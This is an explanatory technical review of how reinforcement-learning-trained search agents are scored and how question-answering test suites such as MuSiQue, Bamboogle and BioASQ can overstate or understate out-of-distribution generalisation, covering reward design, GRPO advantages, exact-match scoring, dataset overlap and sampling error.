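# Out-of-distribution tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning, and how question-answering benchmarks can misstate generalisation

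## How question-answering agents are trained by reward and then tested

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between written reasoning and queries to a document collection or the web before giving its answer. Developers now often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They then test the agent on questions kept out of training, called a held-out test set. If those questions come from a different source than the training questions and the agent still scores well, papers usually call the result out-of-distribution generalisation. The term implies that the agent has learned something about searching and answering that carries over to questions unlike those it was trained on.

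The score alone cannot establish that, because it also depends on what the model knew beforehand, which documents it could search, and which answers the scorer accepted. Any of these can change the score without the agent having learned more or less. The training loop shows where each of them affects the result.

### One attempt at a question

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained open Qwen2.5 models with a standard loop. The prompt tells the model to reason first, to put a query between two markers whenever it lacks knowledge, and to put its final answer between two other markers. When a query appears, a retriever (a program that picks the passages most relevant to a query) searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages. The software pastes them into the text, and the model continues writing. A complete attempt, called a rollout, ends when the model gives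 an answer or has used up its four actions.

One example from Jin and colleagues asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born. The trained agent first searched for the fragrance and found a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. A third search, on McComb, added nothing the answer needed, and the agent then answered "McComb, Mississippi". Jin and colleagues read the extra search as self-verification, but it could as easily be a habit, since training did not penalise extra searches. A comparison model that they had trained by reward but without search wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

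The reward is 1 if the final answer matches one in the answer key (the list of answers the scorer accepts) and 0 otherwise. "McComb, Mississippi" gets 1 and "Houston" gets 0. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the queries, the truth of the reasoning, or whether any passage supports the answer. An agent that ignored the passages and recalled the right town from memory would also get 1.

### From rewards to a changed model

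Training adjusts the model's weights so that its expected reward rises. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give the basic rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its reward. The policy π gives the probability that the model writes a_t (a stretch of reasoning with a query or an answer) after everything so far, s_t. Each gradient term is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make a_t more likely. The rule multiplies these directions by the reward and adds them up, and training moves the weights a small step in the direction of the sum. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the sum because otherwise the update would also push the model towards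 reproducing Wikipedia.

A raw reward of 1 or 0 gives a correct answer the same weight on a trivial question as on a hard one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares several rollouts of the same question. It replaces each rollout's reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model attempts the fragrance question four times and gets it right once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct rollout more likely and the text of the others somewhat less likely.

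| Correct rollouts out of four | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with rewards of 1 and 0, the update for a question equals the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation in the last column. The model therefore learns most from a group split evenly between correct and incorrect rollouts, and nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward. If the starting model (the model before reinforcement learning) gets a question right 5% of the time, all four rollouts in a group of four will get the same reward about 81% of the time. So training draws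 mainly on questions that the model can already answer sometimes.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation because doing so weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Without that step, the advantages in the example are 0.75 and −0.25. Jin and colleagues used an older method, PPO, by default and GRPO with groups of five as an alternative. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards and uses its predictions as the baseline. All of these methods usually penalise the model for drifting far from a reference copy. The choice of method affects how fast and how stably a model learns, but the reward still depends only on the final answer.

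### Scoring the answers

The most common scoring rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if, after light clean-up, it equals an entry in the answer key. *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading-comprehension questions, ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *SAGE-QA* (2026) applies much the same clean-up, including lower-casing and removing surplus spaces, and gives credit if the answer matches any of several reference answers. If the key lists only "McComb, Mississippi", this rule accepts "mccomb mississippi" but rejects "McComb, MS". People scored only 77.0% on SQuAD under exact match, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, as the two most used measures. Jin and colleagues used exact match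 both as the reward in training and as the score in testing.

A single-hop question needs one document, while a multi-hop question needs facts from several. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides multi-hop questions into bridge questions and comparison questions. The fragrance question is a bridge question because the agent can't write the second query until the first has returned the singer's name. In a comparison question, such as which profession two named people share, the agent can write both queries from the question alone.

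Two simpler set-ups serve as baselines. In closed-book answering, which *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) studied, the model answers using only what is stored in its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software runs one fixed retrieval step, typically with the question as the query, and the model answers from the result without learning to search.

Because a model samples its text, the same agent can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Most careful evaluations therefore run several attempts, and there are two quite different ways to combine them. The mean score over k attempts, mean@k, estimates how often a single attempt succeeds; Xi and colleagues report it with k = 8. Pass@k gives full credit if any of the k attempts is correct. With one correct rollout in four, mean@4 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1. (A third measure,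 which *Claw-Eval* (2026) writes as pass^k, demands that every attempt succeed, and here it would be 0.)

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimate of pass@k when k is smaller than the number of attempts run. With n attempts, c of them correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. One correct attempt in four gives a pass@2 of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.25)², gives 0.44 and underestimates pass@k on average.

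The number of attempts allowed per question can reverse a conclusion. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 200 questions and tested it on 100 bridge questions. The starting model scored higher with one attempt, 0.363 to 0.335, but the trained agent scored higher with 64, 0.81 to 0.77. They conclude that training made the agent somewhat less reliable on a single attempt but able to solve problems it previously could not. The evidence for this new ability is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model missed in all 64 attempts, and missed one that the starting model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five.

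Studies of mathematics without tools suggest the opposite. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning paths of the trained models were already present in the base models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 29 school-mathematics problems went from wrong to right after training, but the untrained model solved every one of them within 64 samples. It is unsettled whether search differs from mathematics in this respect. Either way, mean@k is the relevant measure for a user who asks once and takes the answer, because pass@k helps only someone who can recognise the correct attempt among the k.

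*ThunderSync* (2026) notes that three attempts by one trained model do not count as three training runs. Reinforcement learning with a different random seed can produce a noticeably different agent, and only repeated training shows how much agents vary. For this reason, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each experiment in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* three times.

### What can shift between training and test

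Test questions are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training questions and were produced by the same process, and out-of-distribution if they differ in some stated respect. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) formalises this by treating training and test data as each following a probability distribution over inputs x and correct outputs y. This distribution factors into p(x), which describes the inputs that occur, and p(y|x), which describes the output that counts as correct for each input. New topics change p(x), while a new convention for what counts as a correct answer changes p(y|x).

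A search agent's inputs include far more than the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. For an agent, that distribution also covers its documents and tools. The table uses invented variations on the fragrance question to show what a test can change while keeping everything else the same.

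| What shifts | Example |
|---|---|
| Question wording | "Where does the star who launched the perfume Curious come from?" |
| Topic | The birthplace of the chemist who first described an enzyme |
| Reasoning steps | The year in which the singer's birthplace was founded, which needs a third fact |
| Documents | The live web in place of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia |
| Retriever | Keyword matching in place of matching by learned similarity of meaning |
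| Tools | A browser with pages to open and scroll in place of a single search command |
| Answer format | A letter from a list of options, or a full paragraph |
| Scoring rule | A second language model judging the meaning in place of exact match |

These changes are not equally demanding, and success under one is no evidence of success under another. An agent may handle every topic in an encyclopaedia but fail with an unfamiliar tool. A reader therefore learns nothing from the label "out-of-distribution" without knowing what changed. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks and counted all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain. Jin and colleagues trained on two question sets and gave the same label to five others, using the same Wikipedia copy and scoring rule throughout. Liu and colleagues distinguish new tasks of a familiar kind (shopping on eBay after training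 on Amazon) from tasks with substantially different tools, states or goals (mathematics after shopping). They observe that much of the reported evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning is of the first kind.

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so a question that is new relative to the reinforcement learning questions can still be familiar from that earlier text. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then introduced some so that the inputs would be new beyond doubt. Nobody can do this with a large commercial or open model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also notes that out-of-distribution data is harder to define for language than in other areas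 of machine learning. In practice, the term nearly always means that test questions differ from those used in reinforcement learning, which is a much weaker claim than that they are unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Gains, targets and errors

A trained agent's score does not by itself show how much training helped. That requires a gain, which is the agent's score minus that of a stated comparison, normally the starting model under the same conditions. Papers do not always use that comparison. Jin and colleagues, for example, report a 41% improvement for their 7-billion-parameter model relative to RAG baselines. This is a fair measure of how useful the system is, but it combines the effect of training with the effect of letting the model search repeatedly.

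Agents compared under the same conditions must also be allowed the same number of turns, because a gain measured at one limit may not hold at another. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after training on coding, database, tool-use and puzzle tasks while varying the number of turns allowed. With many turns, the trained agents were well ahead. With few turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. This seems to be partly because training had mostly improved the agents' ability to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

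Every claim about generalisation has a target, which is the gain on the questions and under the conditions the claim covers. A test overstates generalisation if it measures a larger gain than the target, and understates it if it measures a smaller one. If training improves an agent by 5 points across biomedical questions but one biomedical test shows a gain of 12, the test overstates the gain by 7 points. Nobody observes the target directly, so an argument that a test misstates generalisation has to be based on artefacts, which are features of the test, separate from the ability it should measure, that raise or lower the score.

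An artefact can distort the score after training and the gain from training by different amounts. If each measured score is the true score plus an error, the score after training is off by its own error, while the gain is off by the difference between the errors after and before training. For example, if the true scores are 30 before training and 45 after, and a scoring fault lowers each score by 10 points, the measured scores are 20 and 35. The score after training is 10 points too low, but the measured gain of 15 is correct.

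Grading errors cancel out in a comparison of two agents only if both lose the same number of points, which is less common than it sounds. If a faulty answer key rejects one correct answer in five, a score of 30 falls to 24 and a score of 45 falls to 36. The measured gain shrinks from 15 points to 12 because the better agent has more correct answers to lose.

Artefacts that training itself changes do the most damage. Imagine a starting model that finds the right answer to 40% of questions but puts only half of its answers between the markers where the scorer looks. It scores 20. After training it finds 45% and places nearly all of them properly, for a score of 44. The level is 1 point too low while the gain, 24 points instead of 5, is almost five times too high. (If the claim concerns an agent that must deliver answers in that exact format, the 24 points are real. What counts as an artefact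 depends on the target.)

Training can change formatting on this scale. In *GDPO* (2026), GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a tool-calling test from 4.74% to 76.33%, while average accuracy rose from 17.88% to 30.18%. But a variant of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.26% accuracy with no correctly formatted outputs, so the accuracy score on that test cannot have depended much on the format. A large change in formatting is therefore a reason to check how the scorer reads answers before discounting a gain in accuracy.

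## Test sets taken from earlier question-answering papers

In most papers on search agents, researchers test generalisation with existing questions. They train the agent on one or two published question-answering datasets and test it on several others. Jin and colleagues set this pattern in March 2025, when they trained on the combined training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on the published test or validation splits of seven datasets. They labelled those two datasets in-distribution and the other five, TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), MuSiQue and Bamboogle, out-of-distribution.

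How far those five really lie from the training questions depends on how people made them.

### How the questions were made

The questions in *Natural Questions* come from people who wanted to know the answer. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built it from queries of eight words or more that several users had typed into Google within a short period. They kept queries that fitted a few grammatical patterns and had a Wikipedia page in Google's top five results. One example is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". An annotator then read the page and marked a short or yes/no answer if it had one, which it did for 36% of the questions.

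Paid online workers wrote HotpotQA's questions with the answers in front of them (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Each worker saw paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles and was asked for a question that needed both. For about three quarters of the questions, the first article linked to the second, which leads to bridge questions, such as "When was the singer of Radiohead born?" For the rest, both articles came from one of 42 lists of similar things, which leads to comparison questions.

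Yang and colleagues also sorted HotpotQA's questions by difficulty. They set aside about 18,000 that mostly needed only one paragraph, then ran a question-answering model on the others and set aside those it answered confidently. The development and test sets contain only hard questions from the remainder, while such questions make up just 17% of the training set. HotpotQA's test questions therefore come from the same source as its training questions but were selected differently, so even the "in-distribution" test in the standard design involves a distribution shift.

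Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from about 95,000 question-answer pairs on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and looked for documents containing the answers only after collecting the questions. Quiz questions often contain several clues. One describes an Allied campaign to capture islands in the Aegean and asks which 1961 commando film it inspired (*The Guns of Navarone*). In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so an agent that searches Wikipedia is well placed to find them.

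*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a dataset whose questions were converted from facts rather than written individually. The paper sampled the facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. After converting them into questions, it calculated how popular each question's subject was.

2Wiki also starts from Wikidata. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, filled templates with pairs of connected facts to produce questions such as who founded the company that distributed the film *La La Land*. For their comparison questions, they took all 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training set and replaced the names with placeholders to make templates. They then extended those templates to questions that compare, for example, the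 directors of two films. The comparison questions and these extended ones make up 51% of 2Wiki. When an agent trained on HotpotQA is tested on 2Wiki as an out-of-distribution dataset, about half of the dataset therefore has wording based on questions the agent was trained on.

MuSiQue has a similar connection to the other training set, Natural Questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built its multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, including Natural Questions. They joined two questions when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other, and discarded pairs in which a strong model could answer the second question with that name removed. Seventeen paid workers then rewrote the chains as single questions. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" combines three questions: where he died (Belfast), which part of the UK that is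 in (Northern Ireland), and what currency Northern Ireland uses (the pound).

MuSiQue reuses questions from Natural Questions as parts of longer ones. Trivedi and colleagues knew that shared parts could inflate scores, so they made sure that no training question in MuSiQue shared a component question, a component's answer or a supporting paragraph with a test question. When they tried an ordinary random split instead, a standard model's F1 rose from 42.3 to 87.3, and the F1 of a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question rose from 3.4 to 69.5. But their rule compares MuSiQue questions only with each other, so it doesn't prevent overlap when an agent trains on Natural Questions itself. Any effect of this overlap would raise a search agent's MuSiQue score, though probably by much less than in that experiment, where models trained directly on thousands of overlapping questions.

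Bamboogle is unusually small among these test sets, with 125 questions. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a hand-made set of two-hop questions that a popular internet search engine could not answer.

### What changes and what stays the same

| Feature | Training questions | Out-of-distribution test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Google queries and crowd workers' sentences | Quiz clues, filled templates, reworded chains, hand-made questions |
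| Topic mix | What Google users asked about, and selected Wikipedia articles | Trivia, and Wikidata facts about both famous and obscure subjects |
| Hops | One or two | One to four |
| Documents | 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Same |
| Retriever | E5, which matches by learned similarity of meaning and returns three passages | Same |
| Prompt and answer markers | Jin and colleagues' template | Same |
| Form of answer | A name, date or number, or yes or no | Same |
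| Scoring | Exact match | Same |

The seven datasets differ only in their questions, and all use the same retriever and the same Wikipedia. If an agent learns in training that short queries get better passages out of this retriever than full sentences do, that habit will help on all seven datasets, but it may not help with a different search engine. Similarly, what the agent learns about how long an answer should be to pass exact match will help on all seven, but may not help under a different scoring method.

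The largest change in the agent's task is the number of hops, and this comes mostly from MuSiQue. Of the 2,417 answerable questions in its development set, 1,252 need two hops, 760 need three and 405 need four. The standard set-up allows four actions, and giving the answer uses up one, which leaves at most three searches. On a four-hop question, the agent must therefore recall one of the facts or find two of them with a single query. Some of the low score on MuSiQue may reflect this limit on actions.

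Some datasets labelled multi-hop also contain questions that can be answered in one step. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model that could read only one paragraph before answering. It should fail on questions that need two, yet it reached an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2Wiki, against 32.0 on MuSiQue. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs was known for a satirical novel, so the model could answer without identifying the writer. This shortcut depends on having a short list of paragraphs. A search agent starts with all of Wikipedia, where many writers fit the description, so it has less opportunity to skip a step.

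### What the gains over RAG look like

Jin and colleagues compared their agents with RAG, using the same retriever, number of passages and copy of Wikipedia for both. The table gives exact-match scores (in percent) for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the gains over RAG (in percentage points) for four versions of the trained agent. A "base" model has learned only to continue text, while an "instruct" model has been further trained to follow instructions.

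| Test set | RAG, 7B | Trained 7B base | Gain, 7B base | Gain, 7B instruct | Gain, 3B base | Gain, 3B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (in) | 34.9 | 48.0 | +13.1 | +4.4 | +5.8 | −0.7 |
| HotpotQA (in) | 29.9 | 43.3 | +13.4 | +7.1 | +2.9 | +6.9 |
| TriviaQA (out) | 58.5 | 63.8 | +5.3 | +2.5 | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| PopQA (out) | 39.2 | 45.7 | +6.5 | +0.5 | +4.8 | −0.9 |
| 2Wiki (out) | 23.5 | 38.2 | +14.7 | +17.9 | +4.7 | +9.3 |
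| MuSiQue (out) | 5.8 | 19.6 | +13.8 | +8.8 | +0.2 | +5.6 |
| Bamboogle (out) | 20.8 | 43.2 | +22.4 | +16.0 | +0.8 | +18.4 |

For the 7B base model, the average gain is 13.3 points on the two in-distribution sets and 12.5 on the five others. These averages are close because small and large gains on the five sets happen to balance, so their closeness doesn't show that nearly everything the agent learned carries over. The gains on TriviaQA and PopQA, which are mostly single-hop, are less than half the gain on Natural Questions, while the gains on the three multi-hop sets are all at least as large as the gain on HotpotQA. Without Bamboogle, the out-of-distribution average would be 10.1, and without TriviaQA it would be about 14.

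This split is not a quirk of one run. Jin and colleagues report six trained agents with 7 or 14 billion parameters, some starting from base models and some from instruct models, some using PPO and some GRPO. In all six, TriviaQA and PopQA gained less than Natural Questions, and 2Wiki, MuSiQue and Bamboogle gained more than HotpotQA. (The agents of each size share one RAG baseline, so these are not six independent confirmations.)

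Larger gains over RAG on unfamiliar multi-hop questions more likely reflect RAG's weakness on those sets than better generalisation by the agents. A single retrieval often misses the second article that a bridge question needs, and RAG scores only 5.8 on MuSiQue. On 2Wiki, adding RAG lowers the 7B model's score from 25.0 to 23.5 and the 14B model's from 25.3 to 16.0. The trained 14B base model's gain on 2Wiki is therefore 31.0 points over RAG but only 21.7 over the model answering without documents.

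Room for improvement does not fully explain the differences in gains between datasets. RAG scores about as well on PopQA (39.2) as on Natural Questions (34.9), and questions in both mostly need a single document, but the trained agent gained 6.5 points on PopQA and 13.1 on Natural Questions. Perhaps half of the gain on Natural Questions comes from learning things specific to that dataset, such as how its annotators phrase an answer. This estimate is rough, because PopQA may have a lower ceiling for other reasons.

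Unlike the trained agent, RAG also cannot search more than once. Search-o1, a method that prompts an untrained model to search while it reasons, helps to separate this advantage from the effect of training. With the 7B model it scored 29.6 on Bamboogle, so repeated searching without training accounts for up to 9 of the 22 points there. The best evidence of transfer in these results comes from MuSiQue, where Search-o1 scored 5.8, the same as RAG, and 2Wiki, where it did worse than RAG. Being able to search again was not enough on those two sets, which suggests that training taught the 7B model something about multi-hop searching that it could use on questions from other datasets.

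Another problem with the 7B base column is that it compares a trained version of the base model with an untrained version of the instruct model. Jin and colleagues ran RAG with the instruct model because base models fail to follow the instructions. The instruct column uses the instruct model on both sides, and its gains are smaller, averaging 5.8 points in-distribution and 9.1 out-of-distribution. An agent can hardly transfer more than it learned, so the larger out-of-distribution gain again points to differences in the baseline.

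The conclusion can easily change with the test set. The 3B base model gained 4 to 6 points on the three single-hop sets but only 0.2 on MuSiQue and 0.8 on Bamboogle, where 0.8 points is one question. It seems to have learned to search once and use the result, but not to chain searches. The 3B instruct model, trained on the same questions, gained nothing on the single-hop sets but 18.4 points on Bamboogle. It still scored only 26.4 there, while Search-o1 reached 32.0 with an untrained model of the same size.

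Jin and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at learning how to search, but size alone cannot explain the 3B base model's failure. In *Beyond the limitation of a single query*, Zhao, Yu and Xu (2025) trained the same 3B base model on the same two datasets, but let it send several versions of a query at once and had a second, frozen model summarise the passages. Their version scored 45.2 on Bamboogle, against 8.8 for Jin and colleagues' version. Zhao, Yu and Xu suggest that small base models often fail to produce valid searches during training. That would leave few successful multi-hop attempts to learn from.

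The results also depend on the training algorithm. Replacing PPO with GRPO lowered the 7B base model's average over the seven sets from 43.1 to 35.0, and its scores on TriviaQA and PopQA dropped slightly below RAG's. Someone who had run only GRPO would have reported that training on Natural Questions and HotpotQA does not help with unfamiliar single-hop questions.

### How much 125 questions can tell

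The largest gain in the table comes from the smallest dataset. If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of all those the test could have asked, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The trained 7B base model answered 54 of Bamboogle's 125 questions correctly, a score of 43.2% with a standard error of 4.4 points. The 95% interval extends 8.7 points either way, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 52%. The interval extends only 1.6 points either way on MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions, and less than one point on 2Wiki's 12,576.

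The uncertainty in a gain comes from both scores. RAG answered 26 of the 125 questions correctly, with a standard error of 0.036. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.044² + 0.036²) = 0.057, which gives the gain of 22.4 points a 95% interval from about 11 to 34. (Both systems answered the same questions, so the real interval is narrower if they tend to succeed on the same ones.) The agent clearly beats RAG on Bamboogle. But the interval contains 13.4, the gain on HotpotQA, so we can't conclude from these data that the gain on Bamboogle is larger than the in-distribution gains.

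The usual seven-set average hides this uncertainty. It gives each dataset equal weight, so one Bamboogle question counts as much as about 100 questions from 2Wiki, which can affect how methods rank. Zhao and colleagues' 7B base agent averages 48.0, while ParallelSearch, an earlier agent trained to send queries in parallel, averages 45.8. About one point of that 2.2-point gap comes from a 7.2-point lead on Bamboogle, which is well within sampling error.

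These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which adds to the uncertainty on every dataset, including the large ones.

### The same dataset under different labels

Because researchers train agents on different questions, the same dataset can be in-distribution in one paper and out-of-distribution in another. Chen and colleagues trained on MuSiQue alone and tested on the four multi-hop sets. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on HotpotQA and 2Wiki and called the other five sets "strict" out-of-distribution tests. One of those five, Natural Questions, is half of Jin and colleagues' training mixture. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted four of the seven sets as in-domain.

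| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | in | out | out | in | out | out | out |
| Chen and colleagues | not used | not used | not used | out | out | in | out |
| Ma and colleagues | out | out | out | in | in | out | out |
| Guo and colleagues | in | in | out | in | in | out | out |

Bamboogle is the only test set that all four papers label out-of-distribution, so an "out-of-distribution average" covers different questions in different papers. Bamboogle also has the widest sampling error of these sets. Even within a single table, the label can be wrong for some of the agents. Ma and colleagues point out that Natural Questions and TriviaQA were training data for DeepResearcher, one of the agents in their out-of-distribution comparison.

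These different choices allow a rough check on how much the out-of-distribution label matters. Jin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and an E5 retriever, but on different questions. On HotpotQA, the agent trained on that dataset scored 43.3 and the agent trained on MuSiQue scored 40.6. On MuSiQue, the HotpotQA-trained agent scored 19.6 and the MuSiQue-trained agent scored 21.7. Training on a dataset was associated with an advantage of only 2 to 3 points. On 2Wiki, which neither agent trained on, the scores differed by 6.5 points (38.2 and 44.7), and on Bamboogle both agents scored 43.2.

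Chen and colleagues also retrieved five passages per query instead of three, used GRPO, and based the reward on F1. Those differences may well have mattered more than the choice of training questions. Still, the small advantage from training on the test's own dataset has two possible explanations. Agents may learn a way of searching that works on multi-hop questions in general, or these datasets may be so alike that moving between them is hardly a shift. Their common source in Wikipedia, chains of linked articles, and templates that go back to HotpotQA make the second explanation credible, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which is right.

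### Why researchers still use these datasets

The suite is still in use in 2026. Guo and colleagues tested on all seven sets in August, again with Qwen2.5 7B models. In September, *ConRAG* (2026) used MuSiQue and 2Wiki. In November, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reported results on all 2,417 of MuSiQue's answerable development questions, but the models were given the paragraphs and did no searching. It also removed 22 MuSiQue training questions that matched a development question or one of its parts, so the original splits were well but not completely separated.

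The main argument for the suite is that it makes results comparable. Zhao and colleagues used the same training questions, Wikipedia copy, retriever and scoring rule as Jin and colleagues, so they could compare their scores directly with the earlier agent's published ones. Their table marks the agents trained on other questions. Without a shared suite, researchers introducing a new method would have to retrain every earlier one. The comparison is still between whole systems, because Zhao and colleagues' agent has a second model to summarise its passages and Jin and colleagues' agent does not.

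Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the test questions are the same. Jin and colleagues reported that their 7B base agent scored 48.0 on Natural Questions and 63.8 on TriviaQA, but Guo and colleagues list the same agent at 33.1 and 44.7. These gaps of about 15 and 19 points are larger than most improvements reported on these sets. A switch from exact match to F1 cannot explain the lower scores, because F1 is never lower than exact match on the same answers. Something else must have differed, such as the training run, the retriever or the documents.

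A second advantage is that people wrote the questions in five of the seven datasets, for varied reasons. The Google users wanted information, and the quiz writers wanted to entertain. Neither group had language models in mind, so their questions are less likely to favour a particular model. The other two datasets, PopQA and 2Wiki, lack this advantage, and they supply two of the five out-of-distribution results.

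Finally, the suite is cheap to use. Trivedi and colleagues paid workers about $11,000 for nearly 25,000 MuSiQue questions, which anyone can now reuse for free. Searching a local copy of Wikipedia incurs no fees, and exact match needs no second model to judge the answers. Chen and colleagues used a public toolkit that included pre-indexed documents. Ma and colleagues cut costs further by sampling 512 questions from each of the six larger sets, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way on a score near 50%.

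## Test sets built from research papers

An agent that searches Wikipedia well may still be poor at searching technical literature, so some researchers test agents on questions and datasets from published research. Experts' questions are expensive and too few to train on, so these researchers use a language model or a simulation to generate thousands of training tasks and keep the real material for testing.

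Researchers can also hold back some of the generated tasks for testing, but this is a weak test of generalisation because the same process produced the training and test tasks. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used such a split in *Autodata*. They had Kimi-K2.6, a large language model, write two kinds of questions from computer-science papers. It wrote each question of the first kind from a single prompt. For each question of the second kind, it kept trying new questions until it found one that a strong model answered well and a 4-billion-parameter model answered badly. They then trained the small model on 1,300 questions of one kind or the other, and tested both versions on 100 held-out questions of each kind. The models did no searching.

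| Training questions | Score on single-prompt questions | Score on repeatedly revised questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Single-prompt | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Repeatedly revised | 0.774 | 0.632 |

Training on the revised questions gave better results on both tests, including the one that matched the other training set. But Kimi-K2.6 wrote all the questions and scoring criteria, and also graded the answers in both training and testing. If the small model partly learned to match Kimi-K2.6's grading preferences, that would also raise its scores on both tests. Measuring how much of the gain depends on this would require questions from another author and a different grader.

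### Generated questions and BioASQ

*PaperSearchQA* (2026) applies Jin and colleagues' training method to biomedicine. Its agents search 16 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. To make training questions, the researchers sampled abstracts and had GPT-4.1 write three question-answer pairs from each. In the prompt, they listed ten categories, such as biomarkers and diagnostic tests, and asked for questions that make sense to someone who doesn't know which abstract they came from. One example is "What gene is mutated in childhood retinoblastoma?", and the answer is RB1.

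GPT-4.1 then listed synonyms for each answer, so that exact-match scoring would accept "apolipoprotein C-III" for "APOC3". A language model reworded half of the questions to avoid the abstract's phrasing. Finally, a random split produced 54,907 training questions and 5,000 test questions. The whole process cost about $600.

The outside test has 1,609 expert-written questions from BioASQ, an annual biomedical question-answering challenge. The table gives exact-match scores (in percent) for Qwen2.5 instruct models. Search-o1 prompts the untrained model to search repeatedly, and PaperQA2 is a literature-search system with hand-designed steps.

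| System | 3B, generated test | 3B, BioASQ | 7B, generated test | 7B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 16.7 | 15.8 | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| RAG | 32.0 | 30.0 | 36.5 | 29.7 |
| Search-o1 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 37.1 | 32.8 |
| Trained agent | 41.6 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 44.8 |

The 3B agent gained 9.6 points over RAG on the generated test and 5.5 on BioASQ. The 7B agent gained 14.5 on the generated test. *PaperSearchQA* reports in its text that the 7B agent gained 9.3 points on BioASQ, but the scores in its table give 44.8 − 29.7 = 15.1. If 9.3 is correct, about two thirds of the gain carries over to BioASQ's expert-written questions, whereas if 15.1 is correct, all of it does. The 9.3 probably comes from subtracting the wrong score, because it is exactly the difference between the 7B agent's 44.8 and the 3B agent's 35.5.

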